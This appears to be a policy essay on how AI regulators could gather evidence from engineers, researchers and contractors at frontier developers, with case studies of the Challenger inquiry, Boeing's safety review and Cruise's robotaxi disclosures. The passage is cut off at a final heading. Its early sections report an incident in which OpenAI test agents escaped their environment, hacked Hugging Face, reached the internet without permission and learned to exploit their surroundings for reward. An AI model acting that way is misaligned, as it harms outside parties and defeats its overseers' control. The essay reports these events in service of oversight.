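# How regulators can get evidence from lower-level employees at AI developers

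## What regulators want to learn from employees, and the ways of asking

Governments trying to regulate artificial intelligence get most of their information from the companies they regulate. The most important of these are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their engineers, researchers and contractors see things that may never appear in an official filing, such as a skipped safety test or an argument over whether to launch. Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and finance have long questioned such workers directly, but AI regulators have barely begun to do so.

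A lower-level employee is anyone who works for a developer but has no authority to set its policy or speak for it. This includes contractors, as well as star researchers who earn millions of dollars a year. An executive is a senior manager who sets policy and can speak for the developer or bind it.

### What outsiders cannot see

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, found that most of what the public knows about developers' practices is what the developers chose or were required to disclose. It listed the areas where knowledge is thinnest, including safety practices, security and the testing of models before release. A 2024 index that scored 14 developers on openness gave them an average of 31% for what they disclosed about reducing risks. Outsiders could not tell whether leading developers had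 adopted some standard security precautions, such as systems for detecting theft by employees.

Evidence about unreleased models is even harder to get, because only insiders can probe a model that a company keeps for its own use. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, an essay from the evaluation group METR, recommends much stronger whistleblower protections because staff are the people who could tell the public that a company had dropped its own safety policy.

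In July 2026, for example, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. Booth (2026) noted in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that no law required OpenAI to disclose this, because state incident-reporting rules apply only to far larger harms.

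OpenAI's technical report followed in late August. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27, and the on-call staff had decided the test could continue. About a month before that, an internal team had noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. The public learned what the team had seen roughly three months later.

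Records alone do not fill the gap. OpenAI brought in METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI gave them six days on site and limited them to the attack itself. It had also failed to keep about 10% of the agents' logs. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, complained that there was so much surviving data that the investigators had to rely on AI models to read it, and that the models often got it wrong. An engineer who was on shift that week can at least tell an investigator where to look.

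### Who knows what inside a developer

Probably nobody at OpenAI knew the whole story while it was happening. The on-call security staff knew about an alert and decided to let the test continue. An interviewer would want to find out, for example, whether they knew what the other team had seen a month earlier.

Evaluation staff know which tests ran, for how long and under what supervision, and which were cut for lack of time. Such routine details can determine whether a safeguard exists in practice. An OpenAI staffer told Booth that the company carefully monitored agents on its internal coding platform, but that models under evaluation ran on a separate system with no monitoring by default.

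Researchers know how a model came to behave as it does. Axios reported that OpenAI's investigation found that agents in one training run increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and that some earned a reward for it. The people who built that run were best placed to notice this behavior.

Data-centre workers work less closely with the models. They can say that a very large computing job ran for six weeks, but probably not what it produced. If suppliers' staff are included, there are also so many of these workers that an interviewer would have to choose whom to question. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how countries could check one another's compliance with AI rules, puts the staff of the chipmaker TSMC and of Amazon's cloud business at around 100,000 each.

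Contractors are easy to forget, but some do sensitive work. Heidy Khlaaf, who criticised OpenAI's test environment to Booth by name, had once worked there as a contract safety engineer. Bommasani and colleagues leave open whether legal protection should cover contractors, because covering them may require developers to build extra reporting channels.

Executives know what the company decided, what it spent and what it told its board. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked when the board's safety committee had learned of the breaches, and why OpenAI had released its next model, GPT-6 Astra, knowing that it was harder to monitor. An on-call engineer could not answer either question for the company. But Blumenthal also asked how OpenAI had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages that its agents had posted on public websites, and Altman would have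 to ask his staff to find that out.

### Three routes to a regulator

In whistleblowing, an employee chooses, without being asked, to report suspected wrongdoing or danger, inside or outside the company. According to Brookings' *Researchers United*, staff at AI companies have asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, to investigate their employer. This route requires the most work from employees, who have to recognise the problem, choose whom to tell and gather enough evidence to be believed before any official has shown an interest.

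Relying on whistleblowers can also be slow. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. Half of them first told someone inside the organisation, but at least 83% eventually went outside it. A regulator who waits for whistleblowers may therefore hear of a problem only after the company has had a chance to fix it and has failed to do so.

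A regulator can ask an employee for a voluntary interview, which the employee may refuse. The closest examples in AI come from outside reviewers with no official powers. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on its own models in October 2025, Anthropic shared internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees. Employees need less initiative for an interview than for whistleblowing, because the interviewer picks the subject. They still have to decide how frank to be, and if the company arranged the interview, it knows who took part.

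Compelled testimony is answers that a person is legally required to give, usually under oath. The usual instrument is a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or testify. Alabama's attorney general sent one to OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in August 2026, as Axios reported. That subpoena went to the company, but a subpoena can also name an individual, who then can't choose to stay silent and risks prosecution for lying. The legal requirement also gives that person some protection from blame, because colleagues can hardly fault someone for giving answers the law required.

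Much of the argument over these routes is about what can happen to employees after they speak. Retaliation is punishment for speaking, such as dismissal, demotion, loss of equity, a lawsuit or blacklisting. A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids the employer to retaliate. Bommasani and colleagues found that existing laws tend to protect people only if they report on the right topics and through the right channels. A non-disparagement agreement is a contract not to criticise the company. Such contracts became a public issue in AI in 2024, when OpenAI's agreements with departing staff came to light and current and former employees of several developers signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn".

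People often confuse confidential testimony with anonymous testimony. Testimony is confidential if the regulator knows who spoke but promises not to reveal it, and anonymous if even the regulator doesn't know. Journalists call confidential sources anonymous. The OpenAI staffer in Booth's article, for example, spoke "under the condition of anonymity", but Booth presumably knew who it was. An interviewer can go back to a confidential source with more questions and check that the person really holds the job they claim. Both are much harder with an anonymous source, but nobody can leak or subpoena a name that the regulator never had.

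### Does the person know, and will they talk?

Arguments about insiders tend to conflate four questions that need separate answers: whether the person knows what the regulator wants to learn, whether they will talk, whether what they say is true, and whether the regulator can use it.

At least 90% of the whistleblowers that Beri and Baker studied understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. But the sample was drawn from lists of famous cases and contains only people whose reports succeeded, so it is weak evidence about employees who saw one strange alert and guessed at the rest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests asking employees to check the developer's official declarations against what they know themselves, which would quickly show an interviewer how much they know.

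Many employees who know something relevant will keep quiet. Employers retaliated against 57–67% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied (the range reflects cases where the record is unclear). At least 43% had worried about retaliation, and at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. The data exclude people who stayed silent, who were probably no less afraid.

Besides fear, uncertainty about the rules can keep employees from speaking. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper on outside checks of whether developers keep their safety promises, notes that staff may worry that merely answering a reviewer would breach a confidentiality agreement. Some do not know whom they are allowed to tell. According to Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, witnesses at a Senate hearing in September 2024, including former OpenAI researcher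 William Saunders, asked for clarity on whom employees may tell.

Anonymity can make people more willing to talk, at least on some subjects. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with people who were promised anonymity, including seven research scientists then working at frontier developers and four who had left. The questions covered the automation of AI research, its risks and how companies make deployment decisions. Nobody had to accuse an employer of anything, so the interviews are weak evidence of how the same scientists would respond to a regulator.

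### Is it true, and can the regulator use it?

A witness's willingness or motive for speaking is not much of a guide to whether the statement is accurate. The better test is whether other evidence supports it. Beri and Baker found an apparent moral motive in at least 87% of their cases and a grudge in at least a third, so the two must often have occurred together.

A staffer told Booth in July 2026 that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Days earlier, OpenAI had announced that another of its internal models had escaped its test environment, and the August report described the sightings from about late May. These accounts broadly support the staffer's remark, although nobody outside the company can say how many incidents there were or how serious they were.

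Agreement among colleagues is weaker evidence than it seems. *Third-party compliance reviews* cites research in which people behaved dishonestly as a group when they shared in the reward, and notes that a model launch or a rise in the company's value is a reward of this kind. If five engineers all say that the testing was thorough, their statements may amount to only one piece of evidence.

Regulators also need the capacity to act on what employees tell them. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received about 24,980 tips, complaints and referrals in its 2024 financial year, and that 47 whistleblowers received an award. These figures don't show how many tips were true, because awards come only out of penalties, which can take years. But critics say that an office of 30 to 50 people handles all the reports, and that true ones can be missed. For AI, there may be no agency able to investigate a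 report at all. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

A report can be true and alarming without describing anything illegal. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own safety policy, which may not break any law. A promise of confidentiality also limits how the regulator can use a report. If quoting a detail would identify the only engineer who knew it, the regulator needs a document or a second witness before acting in public.

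### Staff or executives

The obvious reason to ask staff is that they are closer to the work and have less to defend. A Brookings essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI argues that employees hear more criticism, have less ego at stake in changing their minds and have less reason to maximise the share price regardless of the consequences. ExxonMobil's history offers some support for this. Bommasani and colleagues recount that the company's researchers modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy while it publicly called such projections uncertain, so anyone who had interviewed the modellers would have heard something different from the official line.

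The argument is weakest on money. The same essay says that standout AI researchers receive $5 million or more a year, and concedes that there is no sharp line between worker and owner at these companies. A researcher whose savings are in company equity has a lot to lose if the share price falls. The claim that employees are distant from the share price therefore fits a data-centre technician much better than the scientist who trained the model.

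Executives can combine what the security team saw with what the evaluation team saw. They also control the budgets and can commit the company to a change, which no engineer can do. They answer for the company by name, so a false statement can have personal consequences for them. They are not always on the company's side, and at least a third of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers were executives. It makes sense, then, that senators write to the person at the top. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms* reported that Josh Hawley did so in September 2026, sending Altman 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack.

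Outsiders often do not know enough to ask a precise question, and an executive can give a vague answer to a vague one. Blumenthal avoided this problem in the first question of his letter by quoting the anonymous staffer's remark about earlier incidents and asking Altman to list them all.

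## Engineers and managers at NASA and Boeing

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its seven crew members. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch, and their managers had overruled them. This is probably the best-known example in favor of asking engineers rather than managers about risk. The inquiry's records mostly support that approach, but they also contain some evidence against it, about the risks the same engineers had been willing to accept a few months earlier.

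### The night before the launch

Thiokol built each booster in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them against hot gas. On several earlier flights, gas had burned away part of a ring (erosion) or leaked past one (blow-by). The worst blow-by came on the coldest earlier launch, in January 1985, for which Thiokol estimated a ring temperature of about 53°F. It predicted 29°F for Challenger's launch.

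The *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) uses testimony to reconstruct the evening before the launch. William Rogers, a former secretary of state, chaired the commission. In a teleconference that began at about 8:45 p.m., Thiokol recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F. George Hardy, a deputy director at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, argued that Thiokol's data did not change the case for flying. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about 30.

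During the break, two engineers kept objecting. Arnie Thompson walked up to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint on a pad. Roger Boisjoly showed them photographs of soot from earlier flights. Both stopped when they saw they weren't persuading anyone. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told the vice president of engineering, Bob Lund, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". The executives rejoined the call and recommended launching.

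The engineers' evidence was incomplete. Boisjoly was asked on the call to quantify the danger and said he couldn't. Blow-by had also occurred on a flight at 75°F, which made it harder to blame the cold. Lund testified that Marshall normally made Thiokol prove it was ready to fly, but that night Thiokol had tried to prove that the motor would fail, and nobody could. A regulator would repeat Marshall's error if it took employees' warnings seriously only when they could prove the danger.

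It is less clear that the executives believed what they recommended. In a first-person account on the Online Ethics Center's website, a Thiokol engineer recalls Mason asking in a low voice whether he was the only one who wanted to fly. If that is right, the executives had much the same information as the engineers and shared many of their doubts, but gave way to an unhappy customer. But Mason and Lund remembered a calm discussion of the facts. Mason also thought that NASA's remarks had probably rattled the lower-level engineers more than the managers, who were used to such remarks.

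### How the commission came to hear of it

In a closed session on February 10, 1986, Mulloy told the commission about the teleconference. He said Thiokol had pointed out that the launch would fall outside its experience, and that "we all concluded that there was no problem". Boisjoly and Thompson had not reached that conclusion, and Mulloy left out Thiokol's original recommendation.

Allan McDonald, who directed Thiokol's booster motor project and had been its senior representative at the launch site, was in the room. According to the transcript in the Rogers Commission report, he asked to speak and told the commissioners that Thiokol had first recommended not launching below 53°F. Rogers asked him to stand up and repeat it louder. When Rogers asked whether Thiokol had stuck to that advice, McDonald said no, it had changed its mind. He had just embarrassed his employer and its biggest customer,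 but he still corrected an exaggeration that would have helped his story, which is a fairly good sign in a witness.

McDonald was not exactly a lower-level employee, though. He had managers working under him, and on launch day he was the person who would tell NASA that Thiokol was ready to fly. The commission got its breakthrough because someone who was both an engineer and a manager happened to be present when a NASA manager gave an incomplete account.

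Four days later, Rogers swore in nine Thiokol employees together, from Mason down to Boisjoly and Thompson, in the same room as the NASA managers who had argued with them. This was a poor setting for frank answers from the engineers. According to GlobalSpec, Boisjoly said Thiokol's managers and lawyers had advised the engineers to answer only yes or no. He still eventually testified at length and in detail. About 30 people had joined the teleconference and, as far as Mulloy knew, nobody had recorded it, so the commission asked for everyone's notes. One commissioner, Eugene Covert, wanted to see whether the participants had "all attended the same meeting".

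Some of the most useful evidence came from routine interviews and document collection. The commission and its staff interviewed more than 160 people and gathered about 122,000 pages of documents, according to Physics Today (1986). In one interview at Thiokol, an investigator learned of a monthly internal report on open problems. That report cited a tracking file at Marshall, which showed that NASA had formally listed the seals as a reason not to launch. The public hearings had not uncovered this constraint, which Mulloy had imposed in July 1985 and then waived for six flights in a row.

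The Thiokol engineers could not have told the commission about those waivers. At the final hearing, on May 2, the commission asked five people from Thiokol, including McDonald and Boisjoly, and all five said they had not known about them. The two most senior NASA officials responsible for the launch had not known either. Mulloy, a middle manager, did know. He had testified that everyone at NASA was aware of the seal problem, but the commission checked the records of the final launch review and found no mention of it.

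McDonald could still help the commission interpret evidence it already had. At the same hearing, Feynman asked him whether he disagreed with Marshall's analysis, because most of the commission's information came from Marshall. McDonald described a chart of seal tests in which all ten at the low temperature had failed and all 17 at 55°F or above had succeeded. He said that Marshall's written conclusions did not mention temperature. According to the Rogers Commission transcript, one commissioner replied that the point was plain enough from the chart, and the two more or less agreed. But a less expert panel might have read only the conclusions.

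### Feynman's estimates

The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission and did much of his own investigating. He wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the very low ones from management. A chance of 1 in 100,000 would mean that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

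The engineers were much closer to the actual loss rate. NASA flew the shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011 and lost two orbiters, about 1 in 68 flights.

Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail:

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure per mission |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
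| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The engineers disagreed with one another by a factor of 100 or more about how likely the shuttle's main engines were to fail, although people usually quote the estimates as a disagreement between engineers and managers. The most optimistic engineers were those closest to the hardware, at Rocketdyne. They worked for the company that sold the engines, which may explain their optimism. Feynman's own rough calculation gave a much higher risk than theirs. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three of those failures in the second half. He guessed that there would be one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, which is 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before counting the problems that engineers already knew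 about and had not solved.

The estimate of about 1 in 100 for the boosters did not depend on working closely with the shuttle either. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had an advantage over NASA officials because he had a list of past failures and was willing to use it. He counted 121 failures among nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer failure rate for a mature rocket, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

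Feynman later described how he got some of the engine figures. He had asked Marshall for a couple of engineers without any managers, but the next morning he found managers there too, with a thick briefing book prepared overnight. After two hours of slides, he asked everyone to write down the probability that the engines would cause a flight to fail. Three engineers wrote roughly 1 in 200. The manager, Judson Lovingood, wrote that it could not be quantified. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100% confident, then took off a tiny amount, which turned out to be 1 in 100,000.

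The method is simple and very cheap. If everyone writes down their answer at the same time, nobody can copy the boss's answer or soften their own after hearing it. But Feynman asked three engineers and one manager, soon after a fatal accident, and had just told them that he was looking for a disagreement between engineers and management. His appendix gives the engineers' figure as 1 in 300, not 1 in 200, so his memory or his notes were a little off. I would not rely on the exact numbers, but the gap between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100,000 is too big for these problems to explain.

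Lovingood, the manager who gave Feynman an absurd figure for the shuttle's overall risk, had correctly understood a specific warning. On the evening before the launch, he understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay, and he urged his boss, Stanley Reinartz, to alert the programme's managers in Houston. Reinartz had been on the same call but heard only some questions that needed looking into, and he did not pass them on. An interviewer would have learned more by asking Lovingood what Thiokol said than by asking him how safe the shuttle was.

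Feynman had a similar experience with the workers who assembled the boosters at Kennedy Space Center. Their manager said he had reprimanded them for squeezing a rocket segment at more than the permitted pressure. But the foreman had never heard of any reprimand, and the crew had followed the manual, which was wrong. Feynman found that the workers had noticed all kinds of problems, but they had to report them in writing, and many of them did not write good memos. A regulator who reads only the written reports will miss what workers like these know.

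Feynman did not find the same trouble in the shuttle's software group. A separate team there tested the code as a suspicious customer would, and treated any error found at that stage as serious. He saw no sign that the group's standards were gradually slipping, although managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests to save money.

### What the engineers had accepted

Thiokol's engineers objected to launching in the cold, but most had not been trying to stop the shuttle from flying with seals they knew were getting damaged. Boisjoly told the commission that one of his charts that night listed the reasons for continuing to fly, and that test results had given him a "comfort basis" for flying in normal conditions.

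McDonald went further. Thiokol had cut and burned material off test rings to see how much they could lose before they leaked. He testified that the rings could survive nearly three times the worst erosion seen in flight, and that the engineers "did not feel it was that bad". Feynman ridiculed almost exactly this argument in his appendix. He pointed out that Thiokol had not designed the rings to erode at all, so erosion to a third of the depth that would cause failure was a warning and not a safety margin. He blamed "officials" for the reasoning, but McDonald's testimony shows that engineers had found it reassuring too.

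In December 1985, seven weeks before the accident, McDonald wrote a letter proposing that NASA stop listing the seal erosion as an open problem. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineers Who Fought Launch Given New Jobs*, he explained that a full-time task force was already working on the seals and that he only wanted to reduce paperwork. Mulloy testified that he had meant to refuse, because the problem was not solved, but that staff at Marshall marked it closed by mistake. As a result, he said, nobody raised it as an open constraint in the review for Challenger. Mulloy had every reason to tell the story this way after the accident, but the letter does show that McDonald, an engineer, proposed closing a problem that Mulloy, a manager, says he meant to keep open.

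Bob Ebeling, another Thiokol manager with an engineering background, had wanted to stop shipping motors until someone fixed the seals. Boisjoly recalled hearing him say so two or three times a week, but Ebeling admitted that he had not told the right people or put it in writing.

The Rogers Commission blamed management at NASA and Thiokol, which it said had failed to recognise the problem, then failed to fix it and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. That may be a fair judgement of responsibility, but an inspector who visited Thiokol in the autumn of 1985 and asked whether the seals were safe would not necessarily have got a clear no. Ebeling might have given one, but McDonald would probably have talked about the three-to-one margin. The inspector would have done better to ask what the seals were supposed to do and what they were actually doing, because any of these people could have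 answered that the seals were not supposed to burn and that some were burning.

### What happened to McDonald and Boisjoly

After McDonald testified on February 14, Thiokol took away his job running the motor project and put him on scheduling. A new general manager later made him "director of special projects", with none of his old staff. McDonald told the commission he believed the company wanted to keep him away from NASA. Boisjoly kept a role in redesigning the seals, but said that Thiokol had sidelined him in its dealings with NASA and that retaliation was a distinct possibility. Thompson, who had objected to the launch just as strongly the night before, kept his assignment.

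Thiokol denied demoting anyone, which was true in a narrow sense. McDonald himself said that he had not been demoted, but that the company had taken away his staff and given him more menial work. An obituary from WGCU (2021) nevertheless says that Thiokol demoted him. The transfer could have had an innocent explanation, since the company was reorganising and a vice president, Joe Kilminster, had also changed jobs. Retaliation of this sort is hard to prove because an employer can nearly always point to some other reason for a transfer.

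McDonald also said that Mulloy visited him in March, slammed the office door and demanded to know why McDonald was giving information to the commission without going through Thiokol's management and NASA. Mulloy said he had not been upset, and had only asked why McDonald never raised his continuing objections with his own management before the launch. Rogers told all the Thiokol witnesses that they could come to the commission directly whenever they wanted. He called the apparent punishment of McDonald shocking and said that McDonald and Boisjoly deserved promotion.

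Representative Edward Markey rescued McDonald by introducing a resolution that threatened to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts. The company gave way, made McDonald a vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the boosters (Hackaday, 2021). Boisjoly resigned. Few witnesses can count on a presidential commission and a member of Congress to take up their case. Confidentiality could not have protected either man, because both had spoken under their own names.

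### Boeing's safety culture

In 2020, after the grounding of the 737 MAX, Congress ordered an outside review of safety at Boeing. The investigators planned from the start to question staff. According to the report on the website of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, the panel used seven surveys and more than 250 interviews, read over 4,000 pages of company documents and met employees at six Boeing locations. The panel had 24 members. They included FAA officials and people from airlines, labour unions and the safety departments of other aerospace companies, according to ABC 17 News' *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation*.

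The panel reported in February 2024 a "disconnect" over safety culture between Boeing's senior management and everyone else at the company. Boeing had been calling safety its highest priority, but the panel said the documents, survey answers and interviews "did not provide objective evidence of a foundational commitment to safety" that matched that description, according to The Air Current. Koenig (2024) adds that constant changes to training and procedures had left employees confused.

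The panel's evidence differs from Feynman's because the panel did not have to report on any particular accident, and no flight record can settle who is right about a company's culture. When managers and staff give different accounts, at least one group is mistaken or is not saying what it thinks. The staff's account is more credible here because the panel also had company documents and found that they did not support management's account either.

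The Boeing employees with the most to tell a regulator were those to whom the FAA delegates part of its work of certifying aircraft. They check the planes for the FAA, but Boeing pays them. Koenig reports that they doubted whether they could raise problems without retaliation. Boeing had already reorganised their unit to make interference harder. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024), a summary of the findings, the panel thought this had helped but still left room for retaliation, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who is furloughed. A company can easily give another reason for a disappointing pay rise, as it can for a transfer like McDonald's. AI developers' internal safety testers also depend on their employer for pay and promotion, and most of them have no authority from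 a regulator.

The panel made 53 recommendations. In September 2024, the FAA announced on its page *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) that it agreed with all of them, including seven addressed to the FAA, and was tracking each one to completion. Boeing can complete a recommendation by changing a procedure or a reporting line, but someone will have to ask its inspectors again to find out whether they still worry about their pay.

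## The Cruise robotaxi crash: what staff knew and what regulators were told

In October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by the self-driving car company Cruise dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. By early the next morning, more than 100 employees, including several executives, had heard about the dragging. Cruise then spent the day briefing one government agency after another without mentioning it. Cruise's staff had much less to disagree about than Thiokol's engineers and managers, who disagreed about how dangerous the shuttle's seals were.

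The fullest account comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and its majority owner, General Motors (GM), hired to investigate. The firm read more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Cruise filed the firm's report with a state regulator in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024).

### The night of the crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car's software wrongly registered a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. The car therefore set off again, reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting her either, but that an attentive one would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

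Contractors and remote operators were among the first to know about the crash. A contractor at the scene saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car finally stopped, and took over 100 photos and videos. Cruise told him to bring his phone in rather than post the pictures in the usual chat channel, and he thought this was to protect the victim's privacy. According to a colleague's notes, one remote operator monitoring the cars from Arizona could "see and hear the bumps" and another saw the car already pulling over. The colleague did not interview them until October 10 and 12.

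Most other people found out through Matt Wood, an engineer who was director of systems integrity. He worked out from the remote operators' data that the car had probably moved one or two car lengths with the woman underneath, and at 3:45 a.m. he said so in an emergency chat channel with 77 employees. Staff and executives discussed it in meetings at 6:00 and 6:45 a.m. In total, 109 people attended the two meetings, plus others in five conference rooms. At 6:28 a.m. someone posted a 45-second video from the car's cameras that showed the dragging.

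The executives decided not to tell the press. One employee summarized the 6:45 meeting by saying they were leaning towards "not sharing unless we're backed into a corner". Well into the afternoon, Cruise's press staff were still telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian.

### Four meetings and a phone call

Cruise intended to show regulators more than it showed journalists. It planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions. Wood was responsible for playing the video at all four meetings on October 3. He was one of the first to learn of the dragging, but he did not mention it at any of the meetings.

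The first meeting was with an adviser to San Francisco's mayor, and the internet connection was poor. Prashanthi Raman, a Cruise vice president who was presenting with Wood, said she had not known about the dragging before the meeting, where she first noticed that the car moved again.

At 10:30 a.m., six Cruise employees met six officials from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. NHTSA had asked by email beforehand how the car behaved "following impact" and whether it or the remote operator could tell that someone was trapped. In a preparatory meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel, Alicia Fenrick, had called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly", and the team had drafted an answer in case the officials raised it. They never did, because Wood's home connection kept failing and they did not see that part of the video. Two participants also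 recalled that he once paused the video just after the impact to take questions and forgot to restart it. A Cruise lawyer told a colleague afterwards that the meeting had gone about as well as it could, but that the video had cut out before the car moved again. Nobody from Cruise spoke up during the meeting to fill in what was missing, the way Allan McDonald had at the Challenger hearing.

An hour later, Cruise briefed California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars. Several Cruise participants said the DMV saw the whole video at least once, despite more glitches. The DMV said the video ended at the car's first stop, and one Cruise employee agreed. A forensic check of Wood's computer couldn't settle the matter. Cruise's chief legal officer, Jeff Bleich, attended the meeting and says he left still unaware of the dragging, which a contractor had known about for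 about 14 hours.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides, got only a phone call. Ashlyn Kong, the analyst who took it, swore that Cruise's Jose Alvarado described the car as stopping immediately and did not offer any video (Kong, 2023, *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause*). Alvarado told Quinn Emanuel that he had offered the video and Kong had declined. A Cruise message from October 10, before the dispute began, supports Alvarado, but Raman sent it, and it shows only what people at Cruise believed had happened on the call.

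In the last meeting, with the city's transport agency, police and fire department, the video worked. An official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees present had never seen the full video, and one compared the moment the car set off again to a "jolt of lightning". Wood and the plan were the same as in the morning, so the working video is probably why these officials learned that the car had moved with the woman underneath it when the others had not.

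Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging, although NHTSA requires a description of what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the first report to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging. He sent his draft to Fenrick and another lawyer, who had both just been in the NHTSA meeting, and nobody discussed adding it. Before filing the ten-day report, he asked colleagues for any updates, particularly on the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning that he had no news of her condition, but the paralegal took this to mean that there was nothing new. Cruise first described the dragging in its third report, on November 3, after GM pressed for it.

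### How the regulators found out

Quinn Emanuel does not describe any employee taking the information to a regulator. Some employees worried that officials had not understood what happened, but the firm found that nobody acted on this concern.

The regulators found out from the video and from one another. NHTSA says it discovered the omission by watching the video it had requested, which Cruise sent at 1:40 p.m. on October 3. The DMV said it heard from another government agency. JNY Law, a law firm that reposted a local news story, identifies that agency as NHTSA. This is plausible but thinly sourced. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) heard from the DMV on October 11 that a longer video existed and received it from Cruise on October 19, according to its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023). By then the dragging was public, because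 a city politician had told Forbes about it and the magazine had reported it on October 6.

Most of the 100 people who knew about the dragging probably didn't know that regulators had missed it. Cruise's head of communications wrote that the company had shared everything with its regulators, and an employee who believed that had nothing to report. To blow the whistle, an employee had to know about both the dragging and the regulators' ignorance of it. Only the people in the meetings with regulators, and whoever they talked to afterwards, knew both. An employee whom the agency interviews needs to know only what happened, because the interviewer already knows what the company has told the agency.

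In May 2022, someone claiming to work at Cruise sent the CPUC an anonymous letter warning that employees "generally do not believe we are ready to launch to the public" and were afraid to admit it. The CPUC gave Cruise its permit to charge for driverless rides nearly two weeks later, according to The Drive's *Tipster Claims Cruise Self-Driving Taxis Launched Too Soon, Still Have Big Problems*. Smart Cities Dive reported that the Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, could not confirm that the writer worked at Cruise. Cruise responded that 94% of respondents in a survey of over 2,000 employees had agreed with a statement about safety, according to AutoSpies' *Whistleblower Brings Cruise Robotaxi Service Under Review For Safety Concerns*. But an employer's survey is a poor way to learn about doubts that staff are afraid to admit.

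### The penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, effective immediately. Its reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had failed to disclose that the car moved again. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled 950 vehicles. In December it cut 24% of its staff.

The fines were small by comparison. Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000, and its president raised the offer at a February 2024 hearing after the judge asked why Cruise should not pay the maximum, according to Local News Matters. The final fine was $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise had withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). On September 30, NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of closer supervision (Chapman, 2024, in *NHTSA*).

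In November 2024, federal prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record. The company admitted the charge and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. In return, prosecutors deferred the case for three years and can revive it if Cruise breaks the agreement. The three fines total about $2.1 million. Cruise settled with the injured woman for $8 million, according to SFist (2024).

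### Mistake or concealment

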